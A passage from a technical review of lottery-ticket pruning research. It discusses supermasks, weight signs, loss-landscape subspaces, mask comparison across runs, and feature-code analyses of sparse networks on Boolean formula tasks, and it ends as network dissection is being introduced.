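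In this sense, applying a mask is already a form of training. In the earlier example, four weights start at 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 and finish at 0.05, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1. The cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is 0.67. Removing the two weights with the smallest final magnitudes and resetting the others to their starting values gives 0, 0.3, −0.2 and 0. The cosine rises to 0.99, so the weights point almost exactly towards the trained solution even though none of them has its trained value.

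### Masks that work without training

If a mask does part of what training does, it should improve an untrained network, and Zhou and colleagues found that it does. An untrained LeNet classifies about 10 percent of MNIST digits correctly, which is chance. Applying a magnitude mask from a trained copy to the network's random starting weights raised its accuracy to nearly 40 percent. They called masks that improve an untrained network in this way supermasks.

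They then made the rule stricter and kept only weights that were large after training and still had their original sign. Accuracy without training rose to about 80 percent on MNIST and 24 percent on CIFAR-10. Replacing the remaining weights with constants of the same sign raised it to 86 and 41 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also trained masks directly. They froze the random weights and gave each one a score s. At every step, they kept the weight with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and adjusted the scores by gradient descent. In the best version, they used signed constants and scaled up each layer's weights to compensate for the missing ones. The resulting accuracies, in percent, came close to those of ordinary training:

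| Network and data | Same-sign mask, original weights | Same-sign mask, signed constants | Trained mask, signed constants | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 79.3 | 86.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 37.4 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 39.7 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

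A mask that performs this well contains a great deal of information about the task, but only in combination with one particular set of random weights. If the trained network needs a positive connection from some pixel but that weight started out negative, the same-sign rule removes it. A connection may therefore be missing from a supermask because the task does not need it or because it started with the wrong sign, and the mask alone does not show which. Ordinary magnitude masks have this problem to a lesser degree, because a weight that changes sign during training can still survive pruning.

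*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) describes current work on subnetworks that perform well without training. Mathematicians have proved that a sufficiently wide random network contains one, so the remaining difficulty is finding it. The standard method, edge-popup, freezes the random weights, trains a score for each and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, up to a fixed fraction. The results depend heavily on those fractions. In one test, accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent as the fractions varied, although some of the best masks also kept many more weights.

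Double-scoring avoids choosing a fraction for each layer by adding a dummy score for every real one. In a layer with four weights, it ranks four real and four dummy scores together and keeps the top four. If three of those are dummies, the layer keeps one real weight. The number of surviving weights in each layer thus comes out of training. (To reach high sparsity, Christopherson and colleagues keep less than half of the combined list.)

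They compared several methods on a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, using 5,000 training images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each mask below removes 90 percent of the weights. The two columns give test accuracy in percent and come from separate experiments:

| Mask | On untrained weights | After training the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9 | 83.0 |
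| SNIP | 9.5 | 83.2 |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| Edge-popup | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Double-scoring | 78.0 | 82.8 |

At equal sparsity, double-scoring is almost no more accurate than edge-popup. The same was true of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the two methods scored 46.7 and 46.2 percent at one sparsity and 41.8 and 42.8 percent at a higher one. The main benefit of double-scoring is that it doesn't require a search for good layer fractions.

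The IMP row is the most informative for interpreting masks. Before training, applying the IMP mask to the starting weights raises accuracy from chance to 64 percent, so the mask contains a lot of information about how to classify clothes with those weights. After training, however, it beats a random mask by only 0.6 points, and the dense network reaches just 84.5 percent. In this network, the mask's structure is relevant to the task but does little to explain why the subnetwork trains well.

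### Signs in larger networks

Zhou and colleagues could rely on the signs at initialisation because their networks were small. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the signs in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet changed between initialisation and the end of training, which is roughly what one would expect if the two sets of signs were unrelated. Most of the changes came in the first ten epochs.

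They took masks with 90 percent of the weights removed from three methods that use information from dense training. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse training, RiGL removes and regrows connections as it goes, and STR gradually pushes weights to zero. None of them is iterative magnitude pruning. Gadhikar and colleagues then trained the sparse networks again from different starting weights, with these accuracies in percent:

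| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RiGL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (result of the original method) | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.7 |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Entirely random | 70.6 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

The final signs restored the full accuracy of each method, while the final sizes barely helped. With entirely random starting weights, the learned masks did no better than a random mask. The positions of the surviving connections were of little use for training these networks without the connections' signs.

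Recording which 10 percent of the weights survive takes up to about 0.47 bits per original weight, and recording the survivors' signs takes only 0.1 bits more. But a plot of the mask leaves out the signs, and without them nobody could have recognised Pellegrini and Biroli's line-shaped masks as edge detectors.

*Find A Winning Sign* goes further and argues that a mask with its signs can be transferred to any random initialisation. Earlier attempts to transfer signs had been disappointing, which the paper attributes to the normalisation layers. These layers multiply each signal by a trained scale and add a trained constant. The scales start at 1 and nearly always stay positive, so their signs contain almost no information and their sizes matter. On CIFAR-100, with about 9 percent of the parameters left, the network stayed in the same region of solutions when the weights outside the normalisation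 layers were randomised but kept their signs, and it left that region when the normalisation parameters were also reset.

The paper's remedy changes the training that produces the mask. At each forward pass, the network uses a random mixture of its current and initial normalisation parameters, so the solution has to work with either. With the resulting signed mask, newly initialised networks trained to nearly the dense network's accuracy. This weakens the case that a ticket needs its own lucky starting weights, but dense training is still needed to find the signs.

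### A mask as a subspace

Paul and colleagues asked what a mask made at the end of training contributes when it is applied to weights from near the start. They gave a geometric answer, using ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Each setting of a network's D weights is a point in D-dimensional space. A mask restricts training to a flat subspace in which all the pruned weights are zero. With three weights, for instance, the mask (1, 0, 1) restricts training to a plane. Around each trained solution is a region of similarly accurate solutions that can be reached from it in a straight line without crossing an error barrier. Paul and colleagues hypothesize that a round of pruning succeeds if and only if the new subspace intersects this region.

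Two-dimensional slices of the error landscape support the hypothesis. In early rounds, the network is still inside the region immediately after the cut. At higher sparsity, the cut pushes it out of the region, but retraining brings it back. Eventually the network stays outside even after retraining, and at that sparsity it stops matching the dense network.

At higher sparsities, an error barrier also separated solutions from successive pruning rounds unless both matched the dense network's accuracy. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 62,400 steps, rewinding to step 2,000 gave matching solutions with no barrier between them, whereas rewinding to step 0 or 250 gave solutions that did not match and had barriers between them.

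The mask therefore specifies a subspace that contains good solutions, but not where in that subspace they are. Whether training finds them depends on the rewind point. To show this, Paul and colleagues moved the weights at the rewind point in a random direction, as far as the next pruning step would move them. Whenever pruning succeeded, training from the displaced point led back to the same region. The mask suits that region, so there is no obvious reason for it to suit another run that settles elsewhere.

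**How much one round can remove.** A solution in a flat part of the landscape tolerates larger changes than one in a steep valley. Near a minimum, suppose the loss rises along direction i with curvature λᵢ. The weights can then move a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in that direction before the loss rises by ε. If a cut moves the weights a distance R, a random subspace with d dimensions will probably meet the region of good solutions when

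d > D − Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²),

where D is now the number of weights that survived the previous rounds. Removing a fraction f leaves d = (1 − f)D, so the condition becomes

f < (1/D) Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

If every direction has the same tolerance r, the largest safe cut is 50 percent when R = r, 20 percent when R = 2r and 10 percent when R = 3r. Larger cuts also increase R, because they remove larger weights.

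This formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning sometimes succeeded with slightly larger cuts than predicted, because the smallest weights tend, for unknown reasons, to lie along flatter directions. The landscape became steeper as sparsity increased, so the largest safe cut shrank. This explains why one-shot pruning cannot reach the same sparsity as iterative pruning.

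Few small weights remain immediately after a round of pruning, so pruning again without retraining would remove larger ones. Paul and colleagues found that retraining with either weight rewinding or learning-rate rewinding produces new small weights, whereas fine-tuning does not. A connection pruned in a late round may therefore have become small only after several rounds of retraining.

Maene and colleagues found instead that when pruning a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 worked well, the surviving weights grew from round to round and few remained near zero. This result is not directly comparable with that of Paul and colleagues, who divided the weights by their average size before comparing them. Paul and colleagues also used ten times as much weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training.

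### Whether tickets relearn the dense solution

On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found no barrier between successive matching solutions, but they did find one between the earliest and the last. The effect was more extreme on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, barriers also separated the dense networks from the pruned solutions. The chain of connected solutions extended back to the dense network only on CIFAR-10.

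Paul and colleagues attribute the break at the dense end to the dense network not yet being stable at the rewind point. The first pruned network still has 80 percent of its weights, so training can reach another good solution without returning to the dense network's. Later networks have fewer alternatives and need to stay close to the previous network's solution.

A feature in the final ticket might therefore have been absent from the dense network. The barrier removes one reason for assuming that the two networks work alike, though it does not prove that they work differently. A researcher needs to look for the feature in both networks before using the ticket to draw conclusions about the dense one.

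Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, dispute that there is a real barrier between the dense network and its tickets. Averaging the weights of two networks tends to make the signals inside the averaged network too weak. For example, the average of two uncorrelated signals with equal variance has only half that variance. The averaged network can then perform badly even when the two original networks are otherwise compatible. When Adnan and colleagues rescaled the signals in each averaged network to correct this, the barrier between the dense and pruned solutions stayed small up to 90 percent sparsity.

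Their result weakens the evidence from barriers but does not settle the ImageNet case, because they do not name the dataset used for this comparison. They also fine-tuned between pruning rounds instead of rewinding, which keeps the weights closer to the dense solution. The correction tests whether the average of two networks works after adjustment, which is a somewhat different question from whether the plain average works.

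Maene and colleagues tested more directly whether tickets succeed by relearning earlier solutions. They used large batches to make training stable enough to rewind to initialisation, then added a penalty to the loss that pushed each new solution away from all the previous ones:

penalty = (λ/n) Σᵣ cos²(θ, θᵣ).

Here θ is the current set of weights, θᵣ runs over the n earlier solutions, and the cosine uses only the surviving connections. With λ = 2, the new solutions became nearly perpendicular to the old ones, and pruning no longer found winning tickets. Accuracy fell to about that of the same masks with new random weights. Penalising similarity to only the most recent solution was not enough, because the network then returned to the one before it.

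They also reversed the penalty to pull networks towards earlier solutions. This let pruning find tickets with small batches, where it had previously failed, although the results were worse than with rewinding to a later step.

As a control, Maene and colleagues applied the penalty to reinitialised networks and found no noticeable effect. But reinitialised networks already end up nearly perpendicular to the earlier solutions, so the penalty hardly affects them, which weakens the control. The experiment shows that tickets lose their advantage when they cannot return to a previous solution, but some of the loss could occur because a small network is harder to train when it must avoid so many directions.

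Without the penalty, successive solutions in stable training had very similar directions, especially at medium sparsity. At very low and very high sparsity, error barriers separated them. Maene and colleagues conclude that tickets return to the same general region but not always to the same basin.

Adnan and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 ticket five times at 90 percent sparsity, and the resulting networks' predictions differed on only about 3.5 percent of test images. For networks from five separate pruning runs, the figure was 9.3 percent. Training a ticket again therefore produces much the same function each time, as the relearning account predicts.

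### Comparing masks from different runs

The arbitrary order of hidden units can make the masks of identical networks look unrelated. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

| | Weights from x₁ and x₂ | Mask | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.9 and 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0 and −0.7 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |

Its output is 0.5 · max(0, 0.9x₁) + 0.8 · max(0, −0.7x₂). Swapping the two units, along with their output weights, changes only the order of the two terms, so the network still computes the same function. But the first-layer mask changes from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two masks have no connection in common.

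Paganini and Forde (2020) avoided this problem in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* by comparing masks from networks that started with identical weights. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps. Two unrelated masks that each keep a fraction q of the weights have an index of about q/(2 − q), or 0.057 when q is 10.7 percent.

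Working mainly with a small convolutional version of LeNet on MNIST, Paganini and Forde found that different pruning methods could produce similarly accurate subnetworks with little or no overlap. The same starting weights therefore contain many usable subnetworks, and the one a researcher finds depends on the pruning method. They did not measure how much masks from one method overlap across different seeds.

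Paganini and Forde also found an unexpected pattern in the second convolutional layer, which has 6 input channels and 16 output channels. Magnitude pruning can remove any individual weight, but here it removed entire rows of filters, cutting off some input channels almost completely. The masks resembled those from methods that deliberately remove whole channels. They suggest that some channels contribute little to the output, so the weights applied to them receive small updates and stay small.

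The rows appeared when Paganini and Forde rewound the weights to their starting values after each round, but not when they fine-tuned the trained weights. The task, architecture and pruning rule were the same both times. The pattern may well reflect which channels were useful, but it appears only with rewinding, so its absence from another study's masks would not show that all the channels mattered there.

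Even the values the weights are reset to can change the mask. Resetting each weight to a constant with its original sign gave similar accuracy to ordinary rewinding, as Zhou and colleagues also found. But in most layers, the masks it produced differed more from the ordinary rewinding masks than the fine-tuned masks did. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two procedures have found the same connections.

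### Fitting a mask to new starting weights

Unit order could also explain why tickets do badly after reinitialisation, if the mask gives the connections for a feature to the wrong unit of the new network. Adnan and colleagues tested this by reordering the mask:

1. Train two dense networks, A and B, from different random weights.
2. Prune A iteratively to obtain a mask.
3. Pass the same training images through both trained networks and pair up the units in each layer whose outputs are most similar.
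4. Reorder A's mask to follow this pairing. If P and Q are the reorderings of a layer's outputs and inputs, the layer's mask M becomes PMQᵀ.
5. Apply the reordered mask to B's weights from early in training, and train the sparse network.

The pairing is only approximate, because finding the best one for all layers together is too hard to compute. At 90 percent sparsity, the average accuracies in percent were:

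| Network | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 four times as wide, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 92.76 | 78.37 |
| A's mask with A's weights | 91.15 | 75.35 |
| Reordered mask with B's weights | 89.38 | 72.48 |
| Unchanged mask with B's weights | 88.68 | 71.05 |

On CIFAR-10, reordering recovered about 28 percent of the accuracy lost by changing the weights, and on CIFAR-100 it recovered about 33 percent. It worked better in wider networks, where the units of A and B can be paired more accurately. In a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the reordered mask came close to the original ticket. On ImageNet, it beat the unchanged mask by nearly two points at high sparsity but was still well below the original ticket.

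So part of a mask's apparent dependence on its starting weights is only a dependence on the order of the units. It is uncertain how much of the rest comes from imperfect pairing. The improvement with width suggests that pairing matters, but wide networks may also have more spare units and tolerate mistakes better.

The experiment also does not transfer a mask to entirely random weights. Both the original ticket and the reordered one did poorly from initialisation and improved with a later rewind point, but at high sparsity the unchanged mask did not improve. This would make sense if B's weights acquire useful signs early in training, as Gadhikar and colleagues found in their networks, and those signs help only when the mask keeps the right connections.

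Researchers comparing masks should pair the units before measuring overlap. Pairing requires the trained dense networks, so a study that publishes only its final masks doesn't give later researchers what they need for the comparison.

### Tickets on other datasets

Another way to find out which parts of a ticket are specific to its task is to test the ticket on a different task. Morcos and colleagues (2019) did this in *One ticket to win them all*, and Paganini and Forde summarise the result as showing that tickets can be reused on similar tasks. Such a ticket cannot consist only of details about one dataset.

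A mask found on one image dataset may help on another because photographs in different collections share edges and textures, so connections that help to detect them in one collection should help in another. The mask also sets how many weights each layer keeps, and a good distribution across layers might help with any dataset. Comparing the mask with a random one that keeps the same number of weights in each layer would separate the two explanations.

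Morcos and colleagues suggested that it might be possible to generate "generic, dataset-independent winning tickets" without pruning a network each time. Maene and colleagues doubt this, because they think a ticket works by returning to a solution that dense training has already found. Reuse on similar tasks is compatible with both views. A ticket can contain features from one set of photographs that are useful for another, even if nobody could have constructed it without first training on photographs.

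A ticket transferred to a new dataset keeps both its mask and its starting weights, so its success there does not show that the mask alone is general. To test the mask, a researcher would have to change both the dataset and the starting weights, after matching the units of the old and new networks.

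## Reading a ticket in a small network whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features an image classifier uses, so a researcher cannot check a mask against such a list. A line-shaped mask on a first-layer unit suggests an edge detector, but the network may also contain features nobody knows to look for. Toy tasks avoid this problem because the researcher decides in advance what there is to learn.

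Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, tested how close pruning comes to a known sparse solution. They designed very sparse networks by hand for toy tasks, such as sorting points into concentric rings, and hid them inside larger random networks. Methods that ranked the starting weights without training could not find a good subnetwork as sparse as the hidden one. With ten rounds of training, pruning and resetting, SynFlow found one on the ring task, and magnitude pruning reached much higher sparsity than before. These experiments measure how many weights a method can remove, but not what the remaining weights represent.

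In May 2026, Bebchuk and Shavit took up that question with a task whose features a researcher can locate in the trained weights.

### The task and the embedding

The network has to decide whether a logical formula is true. Each formula is an OR of several ANDs, and each AND joins four variables:

(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₆ AND x₇ AND x₈) OR …

Each group of four is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. The clauses are the features, since a network must have some way to detect each one. Bebchuk and Shavit describe their formulas as read-once, meaning that no variable appears in two clauses, but in some of their runs clauses do share variables. Most of their networks have 16 or 32 hidden units and are trained on formulas with 8 or 16 clauses.

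A square embedding matrix, C₀, mixes the variables before they reach the hidden layer. It stands in for the earlier layers of a deeper network, which would rarely deliver each feature on a separate input. In some runs C₀ is fixed, either at random values or as a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. In other runs the network learns C₀.

The first-layer weights W₁ then act on the mixtures. With b₁ for the units' added constants, or biases, the totals that the hidden units compute are

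W₁(C₀x) + b₁ = (W₁C₀)x + b₁.

The product C₁ = W₁C₀ therefore gives the net effect of each original variable on each hidden unit. Bebchuk and Shavit call this the feature-space view. In a trained network, W₁ looks like noise, but C₁ has clear patterns once its columns are grouped by clause. Pruning W₁ changes C₁ as well.

### Sign patterns as codes

A location is the set of four entries in C₁ that connect one clause's variables to one hidden unit. Two kinds of sign pattern account for most of the computation in trained networks.

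Units that raise the output tend to have four positive entries for a clause. With entries of 1 and a bias of −3, such a unit computes the AND of the four variables, outputting 1 if all are true and 0 otherwise. Units that lower the output tend to have one positive entry and three negative ones. With entries of 1, −1, −1 and −1 and no bias, such a unit responds only when the first variable is true and the other three are false, which is evidence against the clause. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns the 4P and 3N1P codes.

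To measure how close a location is to a code, they count the entries that have the wrong sign or are too small. If u is the list of four entries, T the set of acceptable sign patterns and τ a threshold, the distance is

d(u, T) = min over t in T of the number of positions r with tᵣuᵣ < τ.

They also compute a margin, the value of tᵣuᵣ at the worst position for the best-fitting pattern:

m(u, T) = max over t in T of minᵣ tᵣuᵣ.

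With τ = 0, the entries (0.7, 0.4, −0.2, 0.9) are at distance 1 from the all-positive code and have a margin of −0.2. Changing the third entry to 0.1 makes the code exact, but the margin is then only 0.1, so a small change could break it again. A location at distance 0 or 1 is a near-code.

Near-codes are common by chance, because 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns for four entries are within one sign of any given code. An untrained network will therefore have many of them whatever the task, so counting them is not very informative without a comparison.

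### How a mask rewrites a row

Removing one weight from W₁ affects every variable in the mixture that the weight multiplies. Two variables are enough to show this. Let C₀ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that the hidden unit receives x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Starting weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give

0.6(x₁ + x₂) + 0.8(x₁ − x₂) = 1.4x₁ − 0.2x₂.

Suppose the unit has to learn x₁ AND x₂, which requires similar positive effects from both variables. Training might move the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Magnitude pruning then removes the second weight, which ended small:

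| | Weights in W₁ | Effects of x₁ and x₂ in C₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.4 and −0.2 |
| After training | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
| Start, with the mask applied | 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

The mask has turned a near-code into an exact code without training the remaining weight. This explains, in terms of features, why masks can work on untrained weights.

The same removal can harm another part of the formula. If that part needed x₁ with a positive sign and x₂ with a negative one, the starting row (1.4, −0.2) would have had the right signs, but the masked row (0.6, 0.6) would have the wrong sign for x₂. In a full network, each weight contributes to all the clauses at once, so a mask moves some locations in a row closer to a code and others further away.

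### One run from start to finish

Bebchuk and Shavit illustrate the prune-and-retrain cycle with a single run, using a magnitude mask that keeps 25 percent of the first-layer weights:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, after training | 97.8 percent |
| Mask applied to the trained weights | 72.5 percent |
| Mask applied to the starting weights | 85.6 percent |
| Masked network after retraining | 96.3 percent |

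The mask harmed the trained network more than one might expect from removing its smallest weights. Many small weights together can still change the sign of an entry in C₁, and the masked network had fewer codes than the dense one. Applying the mask to the starting weights instead created many new codes, and retraining added more.

The retrained network had similar accuracy to the dense one but a quite different collection of codes. In one case, a code that the mask had produced in one unit disappeared during retraining, and a code for the same clause formed in another unit. This left the first unit with three all-positive codes instead of four.

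### Tickets and random masks with the same number of weights

A single run cannot separate the value of a particular mask from the general benefit of sparsity. For that, Bebchuk and Shavit compared networks with the same number of first-layer weights. A dense layer with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units has 256 weights. A layer with 32 hidden units also has 256 if each unit keeps half of its inputs. They either chose that half at random or trained the 32-unit network densely, selected the half from the result and rewound. The results are averages over five seeds and three embeddings:

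| First layer | Weights | Accuracy, percent | Exact codes | Dense codes recovered, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units, dense | 256 | 70.7 | 46 | – |
| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 73.6 | 98 | 20 |
| 32 units, ticket from the start | 256 | 76.7 | 107 | 53 |
| 32 units, ticket from epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9 | 105 | 54 |
| 32 units, dense | 512 | 77.1 | 106 | – |

The ticket rewound to the start gained 6 percentage points over the narrow dense layer. A random mask achieved almost half of that gain, so spreading the weights over more units helps regardless of which weights survive. The remaining 3 points come from selecting the weights after dense training, and they brought the ticket to within half a point of a dense layer with twice as many weights.

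The last column counts a code as recovered only if the same unit carries the same code for the same clause as in the 32-unit dense network. By this measure, tickets recovered more than twice as many of the dense network's codes as random masks did. The random masks produced nearly as many codes, but mostly in different places.

The difference was already visible before retraining. The next table gives the percentage of near-codes at that point, among all locations, among those that became codes in the sparse network, and among those that held codes in the trained 32-unit dense network:

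| Mask | All locations | Own final codes | Dense network's final codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.0 | 54.6 | 45.6 |
| Ticket from the start | 37.1 | 69.3 | 66.6 |
| Ticket from epoch 10 | 39.4 | 78.9 | 76.7 |

At the start of training, the ticket had no more near-codes overall than the random mask, but more of them were in places where a code later formed. In the dense network, 59.4 percent of the locations in the last column were near-codes at the start, compared with 45.6 percent under the random mask and 66.6 percent under the ticket. The percentage was even higher for the ticket from epoch 10, partly because its weights had already been trained for ten epochs.

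### Competition between clauses in the same unit

Bebchuk and Shavit followed individual locations through dense training and found that some near-codes became exact codes while others drifted away. Those that drifted away were mostly in units that had near-codes for many clauses at once.

A unit that carries two clauses also responds to mixtures of them. With entries of 1 for all eight variables and a bias of −3, for example, it correctly responds when x₁ to x₄ are all true, but it also responds when x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₅ are true and neither clause is satisfied. It gives the same response to all 70 ways of choosing four true variables out of eight. Only two of these satisfy a clause, so other units have to correct the response to the other 68.

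*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this trade-off more generally. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting features overlap, but this causes some interference between them. Features can also share a unit when there is room to separate them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can cause several features to settle in the same unit, and that noise or a pressure towards sparsity can keep them there. Starting weights would then matter to a ticket partly because they determine which clauses begin in the same unit.

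Bebchuk and Shavit only observed that crowded units lose more near-codes. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, changed the crowding directly. They trained networks on similar formulas, split each hidden unit into two or more, divided its inputs between the parts and continued training. A few extra cuts kept the total number of weights the same. With eight units and eight clauses, the results were:

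| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, 8 units | 78.7 percent |
| 16 units, inputs divided at random | 88.7 percent |
| 16 units, each clause's variables kept together | 99.4 percent |

Random division helps because it rarely leaves two whole clauses in the same unit. Two clauses have eight variables in total, and a random half of the inputs contains all eight with a probability of about 1/2⁸. Division doubles the number of units, so the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128.

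But random division also separates variables that belong to the same clause. Splitting 32 variables randomly in half keeps a given four together only about one time in ten. With eight units to split, roughly 40 percent of the clauses would have no unit that receives all four of their variables, which may explain much of the gap between 88.7 and 99.4 percent.

The gains were largest when there were few units relative to the number of clauses, as expected if features compete for units. Splitting also improved classifiers for FashionMNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, most of which used features already extracted by another network. But on these image tasks, dividing the inputs by estimated features did no better than dividing them at random. Kong and colleagues think their estimates probably missed the true features. The image results therefore support the idea that less crowding helps, but they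 don't show that the competing features were identified.

### Families of codes

Because codes can move between units, Bebchuk and Shavit define a ticket by what the masked starting weights make available. They call a location visible if, after masking, it is close enough to one of the codes that the dense network ends with for that clause, in whichever unit, and if the surviving weights contribute enough to it. A set of locations P is then a feature-space ticket if there is a first-layer mask M for which

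‖M‖₀ ≤ S‖W₁‖₀,  visible(M) = P  and  E(M) ≤ E(dense) + ε.

Here S is the largest fraction of weights that the mask may keep, E is the test error after training, and ε is the tolerated loss. Several masks can produce the same visible locations, so different masks can realise the same ticket. The definition sets no minimum for P, so a mask with no visible locations would qualify if the masked network trained well. Therefore, only experiments can show whether the visible locations matter.

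A family is a code for a particular clause, regardless of which unit carries it. After 75 percent of the first-layer weights were removed, the retrained network recovered far more of the dense network's families than of its exact placements for every embedding. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves families of codes but lets training determine which units carry them.

Recovering a family is a much easier test, though. With eight clauses there are only 40 families, five per clause (one all-positive code and four mixed ones), while the 32-unit networks in the equal-budget comparison had around 100 codes. Any network that solves the task also needs some information about most of the clauses. A random mask would probably recover many families too, so high family recovery is weak evidence that the ticket preserved them. The higher share of near-codes at the right locations is better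 evidence, because it was compared with a random mask.

Masks are also harder to compare when codes move between units. Adnan and colleagues matched whole units between networks before transferring a mask, but reordering units cannot account for a code that moves while the unit's other codes stay. There is also no single correct arrangement to look for, because the logical formulas allow many arrangements of codes with about the same accuracy. By contrast, the recovery proof of Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci applies to hidden networks whose weights are uniquely determined, partly because it requires any two units to respond to clearly different sets of examples.

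### Choosing masks by their codes

If well-placed near-codes are what make a ticket trainable, a mask designed to keep them should train well. Bebchuk and Shavit tested this with rules that ranked locations by their distance and margin, by how far they had moved towards a code since the start of dense training, or by both. For the top-ranked locations, they kept the weights with the largest contributions |W₁ⱼ · κⱼ|, where

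κⱼ = Σ tᵣC₀ⱼᵣ, summed over the clause's variables.

In the two-variable example, κ is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first weight and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second, so the rule would keep the first weight from the start. Ranking the initial weights by size would instead keep the second.

They compared these rules with several others across two widths, three clause counts and three sparsities, choosing masks at various points in the first 20 epochs of dense training. After retraining, masks chosen from codes led to substantially more exact codes than masks chosen by weight size at the same epoch, but only slightly higher accuracy. SNIP and SynFlow did worse.

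Many additional codes improved accuracy only slightly, which is a problem for the view that codes explain trainability. The comparison also favours the code-based rules, because they use the list of clauses and the embedding, which SNIP and SynFlow do not have. Networks with 128 or 256 hidden units could reach nearly perfect accuracy with every rule tested, so the choice of mask hardly mattered.

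Further tests showed that a good mask need not resemble the one from dense training. Some code-based masks trained to higher accuracy than a mask of the largest starting weights, even though they overlapped less with the final magnitude mask. When Bebchuk and Shavit drew new random starting weights, the magnitude mask lost part of its advantage. The two-variable example suggests that this happens because a mask that turns one set of starting weights into useful codes gives a different C₁ when applied to other weights.

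*The Feature-Space Alignment Hypothesis for Neural Network Sparsity*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports stronger evidence that preserving features helps sparse networks in general. In networks where C₁ is visible, accuracy under ordinary pruning collapsed at about the point where C₁ diverged from the dense network's C₁. An optimisation procedure then built sparse weight matrices that reproduced the dense network's features. After the same amount of retraining, networks with these matrices performed well on both logical and visual tasks at sparsities where ordinary pruning had failed. They were not lottery tickets, however, because the procedure could choose entirely new weights, with information from the trained network built into their values.

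### Larger networks and repeated pruning

All these experiments pruned the network in a single cut rather than iteratively. The representative run ranked weights by magnitude, but the equal-budget comparisons used the curvature of the loss to estimate how much the loss would rise if each weight were removed, and they removed only half of the weights. The 53 percent recovery of dense codes was therefore not obtained with iterative magnitude pruning.

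Repeated pruning could well give a lower figure. Retraining moves codes between units, so later rounds of pruning would preserve the new arrangement instead of the dense network's. Learning-rate rewinding might preserve more of the original placement, because it keeps the trained weights. Running several rounds on the same formulas would settle this and would take little compute for networks of this size.

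The masks also covered only the first-layer weights, and every hidden unit kept the same number of them, so highly connected units like those in Pellegrini and Biroli's image classifier could not have appeared. In a deep network, pruning would also remove weights from the earlier layers that C₀ stands for, so it would change both the mixtures reaching a unit and the weights that act on them.

Modular addition, another task with a known solution, provides some evidence too. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, and trained networks often solve it with weights that rise and fall periodically. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) examined masks from networks that had reached such a solution, typically long after memorising the training examples. These masks lined up with the periodic patterns, while masks from methods that prune before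 training did not. This evidence comes from inspecting plots of the weights, but it supports the same conclusion as the Boolean results, that dense training gives the mask a structure related to the computation.

Bebchuk and Shavit do not expect the same four-sign codes to appear in other architectures. To repeat their measurements on an image classifier, a researcher would need an approximate list of its features, perhaps from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activity into more interpretable parts. Errors in that list would affect every distance and every count of recovered codes.

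## Whether single units become easier to interpret

Researchers can compare each unit in an image classifier with a list of things people have names for, such as dogs, wheels and the colour red, even without a full list of the classifier's features. Frankle and Bau did this to test whether pruning improves interpretability by removing clutter, harms it by forcing compression, or leaves it unchanged until accuracy falls.

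### Network dissection

Frankle and Bau measured interpretability with a method from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It treats each unit of a convolutional network as a possible outline of one kind of thing in a picture. The outlines to compare it with come from Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. The method has five steps for each unit:

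1. Run every labelled image through the network and record the unit's activation map, which is the grid of its outputs at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that the outputs exceed at only 0.5 percent of positions in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where it is above the threshold.
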